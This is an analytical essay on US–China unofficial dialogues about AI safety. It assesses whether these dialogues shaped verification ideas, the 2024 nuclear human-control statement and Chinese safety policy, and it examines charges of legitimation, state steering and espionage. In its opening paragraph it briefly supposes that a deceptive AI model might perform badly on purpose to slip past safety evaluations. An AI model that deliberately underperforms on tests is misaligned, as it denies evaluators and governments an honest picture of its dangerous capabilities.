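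In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wants scientists from several countries to work out independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets. Interpreting a good result would be harder. Evaluators who fail to get dangerous behaviour out of a model may not have tried the right thing, and a deceptive model, of the kind the Shanghai scientists feared, might perform badly on purpose. Evaluators can also test only the models they know about, so they would need the declarations and chip records too.

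### Where the verification ideas came from

The main ideas in the Venice statement are older than the scientists' dialogues. In April 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could prove their claims. It groups the methods into institutions, software and hardware, with examples such as third-party audits, audit trails and secure chips. The Venice statement has the same three groups and much the same examples. Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield co-authored the 2020 report and signed the Venice statement. Shavit's plan for declared training runs and chip records came out seven months before the scientists first met.

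Independent audits, audit trails, chip-based checks and training declarations all began in research papers, and the Venice group endorsed them. The group did refine one idea, companies' voluntary "responsible scaling policies". The signatories say their early-warning thresholds and safety cases build on these policies, and the proposals would let governments make such commitments compulsory. Judging by the published statements, the case that the dialogues invented verification methods is therefore weak.

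It's also hard to separate the papers from the dialogues, because the same people take part in both. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and his initiative then co-hosted the London meeting (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). People in this position may try an argument in private before they publish it, without outsiders knowing.

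The endorsements are still useful because they show that Zhipu's chief scientist and the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were willing to sign on to the idea that states might one day check each other's AI. No American paper could have shown this. American officials who assume that Beijing would never discuss inspections learn from those signatures that well-placed Chinese scientists already discuss them.

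These methods may not be needed soon. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible at present (Sheehan 2026). He would rather each country made its own AI safer and exchanged information with the other, using Track II for the less sensitive topics. He does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he thinks an American can often tell from a conversation whether a Chinese official has thought seriously about a risk, even if the official's promises prove nothing.

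The Venice signatories argue that verification research has to come before the treaty, because governments have accepted some past agreements on the basis of trust in the methods for checking them. Both positions can be right about their own period. Verification research takes years, so there is reason to start before governments want it, but a dialogue that keeps asking for this research without doing any will not speed things up much.

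### Where the two countries' documents agree

Researchers can also help by finding topics on which agreement looks possible. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents, mostly from 2023 or later, included laws, standards, government orders, company white papers and technical reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

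They read the documents line by line in the original languages and pulled out 430 passages, labelling each by the risk or policy it described. Two authors independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed any differences. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings.

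| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; formal risk assessments; liability; pilot schemes |

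The strongest agreement is on goals that hardly anyone opposes, such as making AI systems reliable. The moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities is more useful, but the two sides approach them differently. Chinese evaluators listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the Biden order called for assessing how much an AI system would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online.

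The bottom row is discouraging for verification. Declared training runs require disclosure, and most schemes for checking them depend on controlling or tracking computing power. The two countries' documents had little in common on either subject. Dialogue could help close that gap, but nothing in the study suggests that would be easy.

The study has some limits. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently readers labelled the passages. Government agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the sample relies heavily on the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. And as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, agreement on a topic does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

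The authors also have a stake in the subject. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues, and he signed the Venice statement. Conor McGurk, the forum's other co-founder, commented on the paper, which suggests a topic for the forum's meetings. Most of Siddiqui's co-authors work at universities and other research centres, and their method is open enough for others to repeat. Readers can reasonably trust the paper's counts but have more reason to be cautious about its optimism.

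Their advice gives unofficial dialogues a modest role. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), which contains an earlier version of the advice, recommends that official talks cover dangerous capabilities and the spread of AI to terrorists, and that Track II dialogues cover new approaches on which the two sides may already agree. The later paper suggests that governance experts discuss computing thresholds and model registration, which officials in both countries had already begun to work on.

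### A test of influence

Participants often point to an official text that resembles something they discussed. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because good ideas occur to many people and obvious ones occur to nearly everyone. A claim of influence is convincing if it meets three conditions:

- Priority: the idea appeared in the dialogue before officials had it.
- Contact: the people who drafted the official text knew about the dialogue's work.
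- Match: the text follows the dialogue's version closely, preferably in some detail that others would not have chosen.

Dates matter in judging whether the Beijing red lines influenced Chinese AI safety documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 Chinese safety standard mentions AI-made chemical and biological weapons, much as the red lines do. The version they cite dates from February, a month before the Beijing meeting, and a later draft dropped the mention. A Chinese state think tank also renamed part of its AI safety benchmark "bottom lines/red lines" sometime after April 2024. That timing is consistent with influence, but Chinese officials routinely use both phrases on subjects from farmland to Taiwan.

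Singapore offers a clearer case of contact. Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs its AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the same institute, lists secure facilities for testing models among its priorities, which fits the Venice request for secure ways to check developers' claims. The match is loose, though, because the chapter on "verification" addresses an engineering question, whether a system works as specified, which has little to do with one state inspecting another.

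### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The best-known possible example of Track II dialogue influencing governments is a statement from the meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this before.

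Two months later, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, linked the dialogue to the presidents' statement at the Brookings webinar. He said the teams had found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not quite claim that the dialogue caused the statement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, went further and credited the progress to the teams' glossary of AI terms.

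The teams published the glossary in August 2024, too late to have started the negotiations. Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were working on it by November 2023 at the latest. The China expert Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House was already interested in limiting AI's role in nuclear command before that month's summit. Early drafts of the glossary may still have helped experts understand each other.

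American officials also held this principle well before then. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged Washington to affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop". Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, so he may have brought the idea from the government into the dialogue.

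On the American side, the claim fails because the government had already been using similar language for years. For that reason, and because the sentence is short, the close match in wording is weak evidence of influence. Contact is likely, given the careers of people like Kahl, but none of these accounts shows that the negotiators used the dialogue's work.

The claim is stronger on the Chinese side, because Washington lacked Beijing's consent. Sullivan recalls that Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so to agree, China would have to differ openly with Moscow. A Chinese expert who had discussed the principle with Americans for years could have told Beijing that it was not a trap. Fu Ying, who led the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue, is a former vice foreign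 minister and would have known which officials to approach.

No public Chinese account of such a conversation exists. Sullivan praises Track II talks in his essay, but he doesn't credit them with the statement and says they are no substitute for talks between governments. At most, the evidence suggests that the dialogue may have helped make an existing American idea acceptable in Beijing. A dated record of Chinese participants briefing their government before the negotiations would make that case much stronger.

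The principle was also unusually easy to adopt. Sullivan admits that it is hard to find a reasonable person who would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and the presidents did not agree on a way to check whether either country complies. A red line on cyberattacks or self-improving AI would restrict work that companies in both countries are doing, and it would mean little without inspections. No government has yet adopted a proposal of that kind from the scientists' dialogues.

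## The charge that dialogue gives standing to rival governments and surveillance-linked institutions

Supporters take the signatures of Chinese scientists as a sign that well-placed people in China worry about AI, but critics think the signatures benefit Beijing. Within seven months of the Venice meeting, the US Commerce Department had put two organisations represented among the signatories, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for helping to modernise China's military. To critics, this meant Western scientists had lent their reputations to two organisations that work for a rival's armed forces.

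### The argument at full strength

An American expert who signs a joint statement can publicly attack Washington's AI policy and keep her job. Her Chinese co-signer may run a state-funded institute, advise the ministry that writes the rules, and know which subjects to avoid. The statement lists them as equals, and most readers will assume that both can say what they think, so a government's position can pass for a scientific opinion.

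A government also gives up very little by taking part. Beijing can let its experts endorse red lines without adopting any, then cite the experts' concern when it asks other countries to accept its leadership. It is already seeking to lead. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Premier Li Qiang backed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, in 2025 when he launched a global governance plan that competes with the Trump administration's.

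Foreign participants who want to be invited back have a reason not to bring up censorship or surveillance. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a national internet ID would extend the state's control over citizens. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Foreign delegations regularly meet Tsinghua professors who advise the government on AI. If they never hear from someone like Lao, they may conclude that Chinese experts worry about losing control of AI but not about state surveillance.

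Wang adds that Beijing's idea of "AI safety" includes ideological control. Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and tests of major Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. An American who endorses "AI safety" with a Chinese official may therefore endorse more than she intends. Wang warns that if official negotiations treat Beijing's priorities as all of China's concerns, they could strengthen the system that silences everyone else. The warning applies at least as well to private meetings, which are supposed to reach people whom officials do not. But Wang also thinks that some cooperation is necessary, so she is arguing about how to talk to China, not whether to.

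Others oppose talking at all. In a Wall Street Journal newsletter column reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler argues that a government which uses advanced technology to repress minorities cannot be a reliable partner on AI. He says the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only American force made them comply. That is a good reason to insist on verification but a weaker reason to avoid meetings. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that countries can cooperate without trust, and that a model that helps terrorists endangers both the United States and China, whichever country built it.

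### Which participants have military or surveillance ties

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the Beijing Academy and a related company developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes", and acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support military modernisation. The entry for Zhipu in the Federal Register (2025) is vaguer, accusing the company and its subsidiaries of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees", according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025).

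Neither notice names a weapon, a military customer or a particular model. The officials who decide on listings need only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens American interests, and they work for the government that is competing with China. The listings are serious accusations, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the academy designs targeting software, for example, or only once sold the army a translation tool. Both listings came after the Beijing and Venice statements, so the Western signatories did not knowingly sign beside blacklisted organisations.

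The best-documented surveillance case involves iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm that was among 17 companies to endorse a set of Chinese AI safety commitments in December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The US Commerce Department had blacklisted iFlytek in October 2019, along with several makers of cameras and facial recognition software, over human rights abuses in Xinjiang that included high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs. Signing did not require iFlytek to meet any foreigners or say anything about Xinjiang, so a company can promise to test its models for dangerous abilities without addressing its critics' main complaint.

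Some accusations are less specific. Before an event in April 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan objected that Tsinghua has "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", as Fox News reported. Every major Chinese university has such ties, so a rule against them would leave almost nobody in China to talk to.

Military ties are also common on the American side. The American delegation in Thailand included the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A dialogue about military AI needs people who know how armies use it. Critics have a stronger case when they object to meeting a company that helps a state persecute a minority, because the subject of the meeting does not require that company to be there.

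### The Sanders panel

Critics made the legitimation charge most publicly about a panel open to public view, not a Track II meeting. On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, chaired a panel at the US Capitol on the existential risks of AI. It lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live, with two of the four speakers joining by video from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. Sanders asked the questions himself, as at a Senate hearing, and the speakers knew they could be quoted.

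The Chinese speakers were Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They appeared with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript titled *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

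Sanders began by asking whether scientists who warn of human extinction are exaggerating. Tegmark put the risk well above 20% if AI stays unregulated, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng gave no number but said there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. He said he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement against building it. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run because he thought a future AI might become "super altruistic" if people first learned to treat other species better.

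Xue spoke mainly about policy. He called international efforts fragmented, and said China regulates quickly and adaptably and seldom imposes heavy punishment, though with "weaknesses and problems here and there". He wanted people to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a US–China race and look for areas where both countries could benefit, such as safety standards. He also proposed that they help poorer countries get access to AI.

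The two Western speakers argued from self-interest. Tegmark said that Reagan and Gorbachev had not trusted each other either, and that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a machine to overthrow it. Krueger said the US government had never gone to China with a plain proposal to stop.

Critics can find support in the transcript. Zeng said the world needs scientists to keep "a very independent role", and described all four speakers as coming from science and science policy. Yet he sits on an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and Xue chairs it. Sanders did mention both posts when he introduced Zeng and Xue.

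Nobody asked about censorship or state surveillance in China. The closest the discussion came was when Sanders asked about children and social media, and Xue mentioned recent Chinese rules to ensure that information "would be accurate and be true". The obvious follow-up was to ask who decides what is true, but Sanders thanked him and turned to Tegmark. Asking it would have taken only a minute, though the panel was about extinction and time was short.

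### The objections and Sanders's reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the panel before it took place, complaining that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent saw more danger in a country other than America setting the rules. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, was more measured, telling Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them.

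The Washington Post then ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". The Post said Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. In Pekingnology's transcript, however, Xue lists the UN's efforts among those that are not working well enough, and Zeng mentions the UN only to recall briefing the Security Council.

Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that many people had pointed out that the presence of Sanders's guests "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". Much of the column was instead about Sanders's bill to halt the building of data centres, and Grogan hinted that foreign money was behind opposition to them.

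Sanders had told reporters on the day of the panel, in reply to Bessent, that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). His reply answers the claim that any contact with China confers standing, since a presidential summit confers far more. But it doesn't quite answer Bessent, who could consistently negotiate with Beijing and still object to its advisers commenting on American law in the Capitol.

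On 11 May, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to let scientists develop red lines and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). When Reuters reported in July that official AI talks were likely in September, with Bessent expected to lead the American side, Sanders wrote "Better late than never", according to Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks*. He had some reason to feel vindicated about the value of talking, but the panel did not bring about the talks. During the panel, Sanders said a newspaper had already reported, the week before, that AI safety would be on the summit agenda.

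### Did the Chinese side gain standing?

Tsinghua publicised the event. A news item from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), said that American and Chinese scholars had issued a "joint warning". The speakers had agreed on a good deal, but they had issued no joint text. A week later the institute published what it called a transcript of Xue's exchange with Senator Sanders, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In it, Sanders asks about a lecture in which Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". That question does not appear in Pekingnology's transcript, and Tsinghua's version omits the exchange about children and accurate information. The institute may simply have posted Xue's prepared notes, but its account made the event look tidier than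 it was.

Still, a university web page is modest evidence of a propaganda victory. China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and holds meetings between its president and America's, so a video call with a senator adds little to its standing. The gain could be larger for a new or obscure institution. A Chinese institute with little money and no regulatory power may owe much of its importance to the foreigners who agree to meet it, and can use their visits to win funding or attention at home. Critics would do better to examine what a particular institute gains than to worry about the standing of China as a whole.

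### What the reaction suggests about private meetings

Bessent, Harrigan and Sobolik all objected to the guests before anyone on the panel had spoken, so Sobolik at least would presumably object to a private meeting with the same people. Harrigan's complaint was partly about the place. He accused Sanders of giving China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI, which would be a hard charge to make against a seminar in Singapore.

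The uproar also gave cautious Americans a reason to keep such contacts quiet. A company engineer or former official who saw it might still attend a private dialogue, but would probably be less willing to have the guest list published. Secrecy can also make a misleading account harder to correct. When Tsinghua described the panel as a joint warning, anyone could check the recording. But if a Chinese institute misdescribes a meeting held under the Chatham House rule, the other participants can deny its account but may not be free to explain what happened.

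A single event can't show much about how Washington would treat private dialogues. Sanders is a self-described democratic socialist who wants to stop data centre construction, and some of his critics would have attacked the panel whoever sat on it. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* notes that he was also rejecting the idea of an AI race with China, which dominates both parties. A retired general who accepted that idea and went to Thailand to discuss accident standards would be harder to attack.

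### What Western companies and Washington gain

The same suspicion applies to American AI companies. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence the same day. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that the companies admit they may not be able to control the models they are releasing. A company in that position would benefit from evidence that it is cautious, and sending a researcher to discuss red lines with Chinese scientists costs much less than delaying a product.

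However, a company gets public credit only for what the public knows about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere made no announcement when their staff met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, which suggests they were not seeking public credit. They may have hoped instead to convince government officials that they take the risks seriously and need no new law to make them do so. There is no public evidence that any official treated a company more leniently for this reason.

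Dialogue can also weaken a company's best excuse for racing. American AI leaders often say that they have to race because China will not stop, although Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that they have put the fiercest pressure on one another since ChatGPT. An executive who has heard Chinese scientists call for limits on superintelligence will find it harder to claim that nobody in China is interested in them. The executive can still use the excuse, because those scientists do not control China's AI companies, but will have to explain this.

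The US government also benefits from dialogue. The agreement to cooperate on AI guardrails, one of the few concrete results of the May summit, let both presidents appear careful while their countries kept competing. Kimmel conceded that governments may like talks for this reason. An unofficial dialogue gives US officials less cover than a summit, because they can't easily take credit for a meeting while reserving the right to deny its outcome.

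### Does engagement help safety advocates in China?

Defenders reply that outside recognition strengthens the people in Beijing who would make Chinese AI safer. A Chinese scientist who wants money for safety research competes with colleagues who want faster models. The scientist may have a better chance if they can show officials that foreign experts share their worry and bring home a test that a Chinese laboratory can run, in which case the standing that critics resent is useful.

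Chinese companies and laboratories have done more on safety since these dialogues began. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the December 2024 commitments, promising to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously and allow some external oversight. The state-linked think tank behind the commitments asked the companies for details of their teams and tests by March 2025, and pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry, but noted that they were not binding.

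In July 2025 companies renewed the pledges, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then China's most famous AI company, was missing from the second list. When Sanders asked Xue in April 2026 what China was doing about AI risks, the most recent company commitments Xue mentioned were those from July 2025.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and companies from several other countries agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. Two more Chinese companies signed later. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers reviewed them in 2025, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Senior people from Zhipu signed the scientists' statements both before and after Seoul. If meeting foreign scientists changes what companies do, the effect should have been visible at Zhipu, so the company's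 failure to comply is awkward for defenders of dialogue.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has a better record. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. Before this, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception or help with chemical and biological weapons. The lab ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark remarked on how closely its choice of risks and methods matched British and American work. Other researchers can examine these published results, which makes them stronger evidence than a pledge, but they do not show whether any Chinese company held back a model because of them.

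In February 2025, China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its leaders include Xue, Zeng and Andrew Yao, who helped to convene the scientists' dialogues, and Fu Ying, who led Tsinghua's side of the Brookings talks. The blacklisted Beijing Academy is a founding member. AI Frontiers found later that year that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and that it mainly represented China abroad. The association is the critics' best evidence, because an organisation that exists mostly to meet foreigners gets its standing from them and has little power to improve safety at home.

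### What followed engagement, and what engagement caused

Most of this progress has other possible explanations. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety was already becoming a higher priority for Beijing by August 2024, though it was still entangled with competition and technological ambition. A Communist Party plenum had called for an AI safety supervision system the month before. Companies that wanted to please the government therefore had reason to sign a safety pledge that December, whether or not any professor had attended the Venice dialogue. Foreign methods can also spread without meetings, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish their risk policies and anyone can download Inspect.

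Two documents appear to draw on the scientists' dialogue. Concordia AI found that researchers from Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory in Beijing, quoted the Venice meeting's warnings when explaining China's new AI safety framework in a journal that a state cybersecurity body oversees. The safety association's founding document also includes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, which the Venice statement had proposed five months earlier. The phrase is fairly distinctive and Yao belongs to both groups, so the dialogue probably influenced that document. But the people who carried the idea to the association already agreed with it, and the association could not enforce a threshold.

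There is no comparable evidence that a private meeting led a Chinese company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or to delay a release. Such evidence might come from a company's internal records or a Chinese official's account. So far, defenders can fairly say that these dialogues have given Chinese safety advocates ideas and phrases, but have not shown that the advocates gained power.

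Foreign support may even count against Chinese scientists. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country's technology. A scientist who comes home from Venice asking for limits on AI is open to that suspicion. Washington made dialogue harder when it blacklisted the Beijing Academy, an important convener of AI researchers in Beijing. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to have a chilling effect, and nervous Americans are likely to avoid the academy's safety researchers as well as whoever builds its military models.

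## The charge that states steer the dialogues, including through united front work

Some critics think Beijing plans for Chinese institutes to gain standing from their foreign visitors, though this can happen without planning. They say the state picks the Chinese delegates, decides what they will discuss, and sometimes sends people whose real job is to influence the foreigners or spy on them. People in Washington tend to call all of this "united front work", the Chinese Communist Party's organised effort to win over people and groups outside the Party. The term properly covers only part of it, and each accusation needs different evidence.

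### Four kinds of state involvement

The mildest form of state involvement is ordinary approval. A professor at a Chinese state university normally needs permission to attend a meeting abroad and may have to report on it afterwards. Because this is routine at Chinese universities, it is little evidence that the state is steering a particular meeting.

Agenda steering means getting a dialogue to take up subjects that suit a government and drop those that don't. Officials can do this openly, through participants who sincerely agree with them. In united front work, by contrast, Chinese Communist Party bodies cultivate people as allies. Covert intelligence activity requires lying about who someone works for, as when an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, poses as a scholar.

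| Kind | How it might appear in a dialogue | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State approval | Delegates need permission to attend and give similar prepared answers | Travel rules, or delegates' accounts of coordinating beforehand |
| Agenda steering | One side insists on discussing export controls or refuses to discuss surveillance | Drafts of the agenda or joint statement that reveal who asked for each change |
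| United front work | A Party-run association sponsors the meeting and courts foreign guests | Documents that tie the organiser's staff, money or instructions to a united front body |
| Covert intelligence | A "scholar" is a serving officer, or someone offers a guest money for information | Personnel records, court cases, defectors' testimony |

Evidence of one kind of state involvement does not establish another. Chinese participants told Wheeler that they held coordination sessions before the nuclear dialogues, which confirms something close to state approval but not spying.

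United front work and intelligence work do overlap in practice. In his 2023 testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, the Australian researcher Alex Joske describes them as separate activities that the Chinese Communist Party deliberately integrates. He quotes the Party leader Zhou Enlai, who in 1939 advocated "nestling intelligence in the united front". Ministry of State Security officers have posed as united front officials and recruited agents from the networks those officials built. A united front body behind a dialogue is therefore good reason to look for intelligence officers too, but it doesn't prove that they are involved.

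### How far the term "united front" stretches

The Party's United Front Work Department manages relations with groups the Party does not directly control. Mareike Ohlberg (2023), a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund who testified at the same hearing, listed its twelve official target groups. Most consist of Chinese citizens, including private entrepreneurs, religious believers, intellectuals outside the Party and people who have studied abroad. Foreigners with no Chinese ancestry are included only if officials put them in the last group, "other persons" with whom the Party needs to unite. Other organisations handle "friendly exchanges" with foreigners, and the Party's propaganda system tries to shape foreign opinion. Ohlberg cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Fedasiuk that China spent at least $2.6 billion on united front work in 2019, about 23% of it on work abroad.

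Under this narrow definition, a Chinese computer scientist who earned a doctorate in America and returned home is a target of united front work, because the department is supposed to keep such people loyal. Calling the same person an agent of united front work requires further evidence.

Many American officials use a broader definition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's United Front Work* (2026), a primer excerpted from the commission's 2023 report, applies the term to all the ways Party and government bodies co-opt or coerce outsiders, including foreigners. It lists the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries among the organisations under the department "and related organs". Joske, however, says in The Strategist's *Seeing the CCP's external influence work through Beijing's eyes* (2022) that the association has little to do with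 the department, and he criticises the former secretary of state Mike Pompeo for calling it the department's public face.

The broader usage has some basis. Ohlberg explains that the same principles guide all the Party's dealings with outsiders: build the widest possible alliance and isolate the main enemy, which abroad is the United States. Xi Jinping has also told every Party official to take part in united front work. But if every official does it, every meeting with an official counts as united front work, and the label can't distinguish a dialogue that the Party runs from one that it merely allows. Under the narrow usage, someone could at least establish whether a united front body organised, paid for or directed a meeting.

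### Unequal independence

Chinese participants have less room to disagree with their government than Western ones. Guest and colleagues think the Chinese government probably has more political influence over both universities and companies than the US government does. Ohlberg adds that united front work can "mimic the appearance of civil society" while keeping any important group under the Party's control or guidance. A Chinese policy institute may therefore resemble an American think tank, with a website, a board and a research programme, but have far less freedom. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences were similarly constrained.

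Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise an American who hears a Chinese scientist endorse a limit on AI may feel deceived when the scientist's institute ignores it, even though the scientist may have been sincere and had no say in the matter.

### Spies in think tanks

The best-documented case of covert activity involves China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank. In *'Spies and Lies'* (2023), an interview with Mercy Kuo named after his book, Joske said that a Ministry of State Security (MSS) bureau specialising in influence over foreign elites had run the forum since its founding. Undercover officers held posts there as leaders and scholars. In the early 2000s foreigners regarded the forum as unusually well connected, and the US embassy quoted the forum's officers in dozens of cables.

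Ding Huisong, the forum's vice president, was one of these officers. Joske told Lee, in *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*, that Ding was a career MSS employee who presented himself as a liberal inside the Party establishment. According to Joske, the forum's officers assured visitors that China would inevitably become democratic and helped them meet Chinese leaders. The same officers were running agents in the United States and trying to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met. The forum also produced the theory of China's "peaceful rise", which Joske considers a deception.

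In an earlier case, the financier George Soros set up a China Fund in the 1980s to support independent civic groups. *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, the law professor Julian Ku's 2023 review of Joske's book, recounts how the fund had to take a Chinese partner, which turned out to be a front led by a senior MSS agent. The partner then used Soros's name to gain respectability at home and abroad.

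Ku accepts that the MSS penetrated almost every kind of high-level contact between American elites and China, but he doubts that this changed American policy much. In the early 2000s China was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea, and the United States was busy with wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. American officials also had their own reasons to believe that China would rise peacefully. Ku's doubt seems right. Joske has good evidence of who ran the forum, but it is much harder to prove what American presidents would have done without it.

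The same deception could be used in an AI dialogue. A supposed policy expert might confide that Beijing is terrified of losing control of AI and would slow down if Washington went first. Americans who already hoped so would easily believe it, and it might be partly true. They could guard against being misled by giving more weight to what China does, such as how much it spends on chips and whether its regulators ever delay a model. It would also be harder to pose as a computer scientist with decades of published research and former students than as a scholar of international relations, though an intelligence agency could still question or pressure a real scientist.

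Sometimes the connection to the state is hardly secret. In a footnote to its primer, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations a front for the Ministry of State Security that engages foreign think-tank experts. Concordia AI, in a survey of Chinese views on the official AI talks, calls it one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks and summarises an essay it published in May 2026 on how the two countries might coexist. Both descriptions can be accurate. Americans who meet its researchers have a published warning about the connection, which the forum's guests did not have.

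### Steering the agenda on AI

Beijing can gain from an AI dialogue without hiding anything, because "safety" covers more in Chinese policy than most foreign scientists mean by it. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards for AI services that took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, the standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions, some of which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

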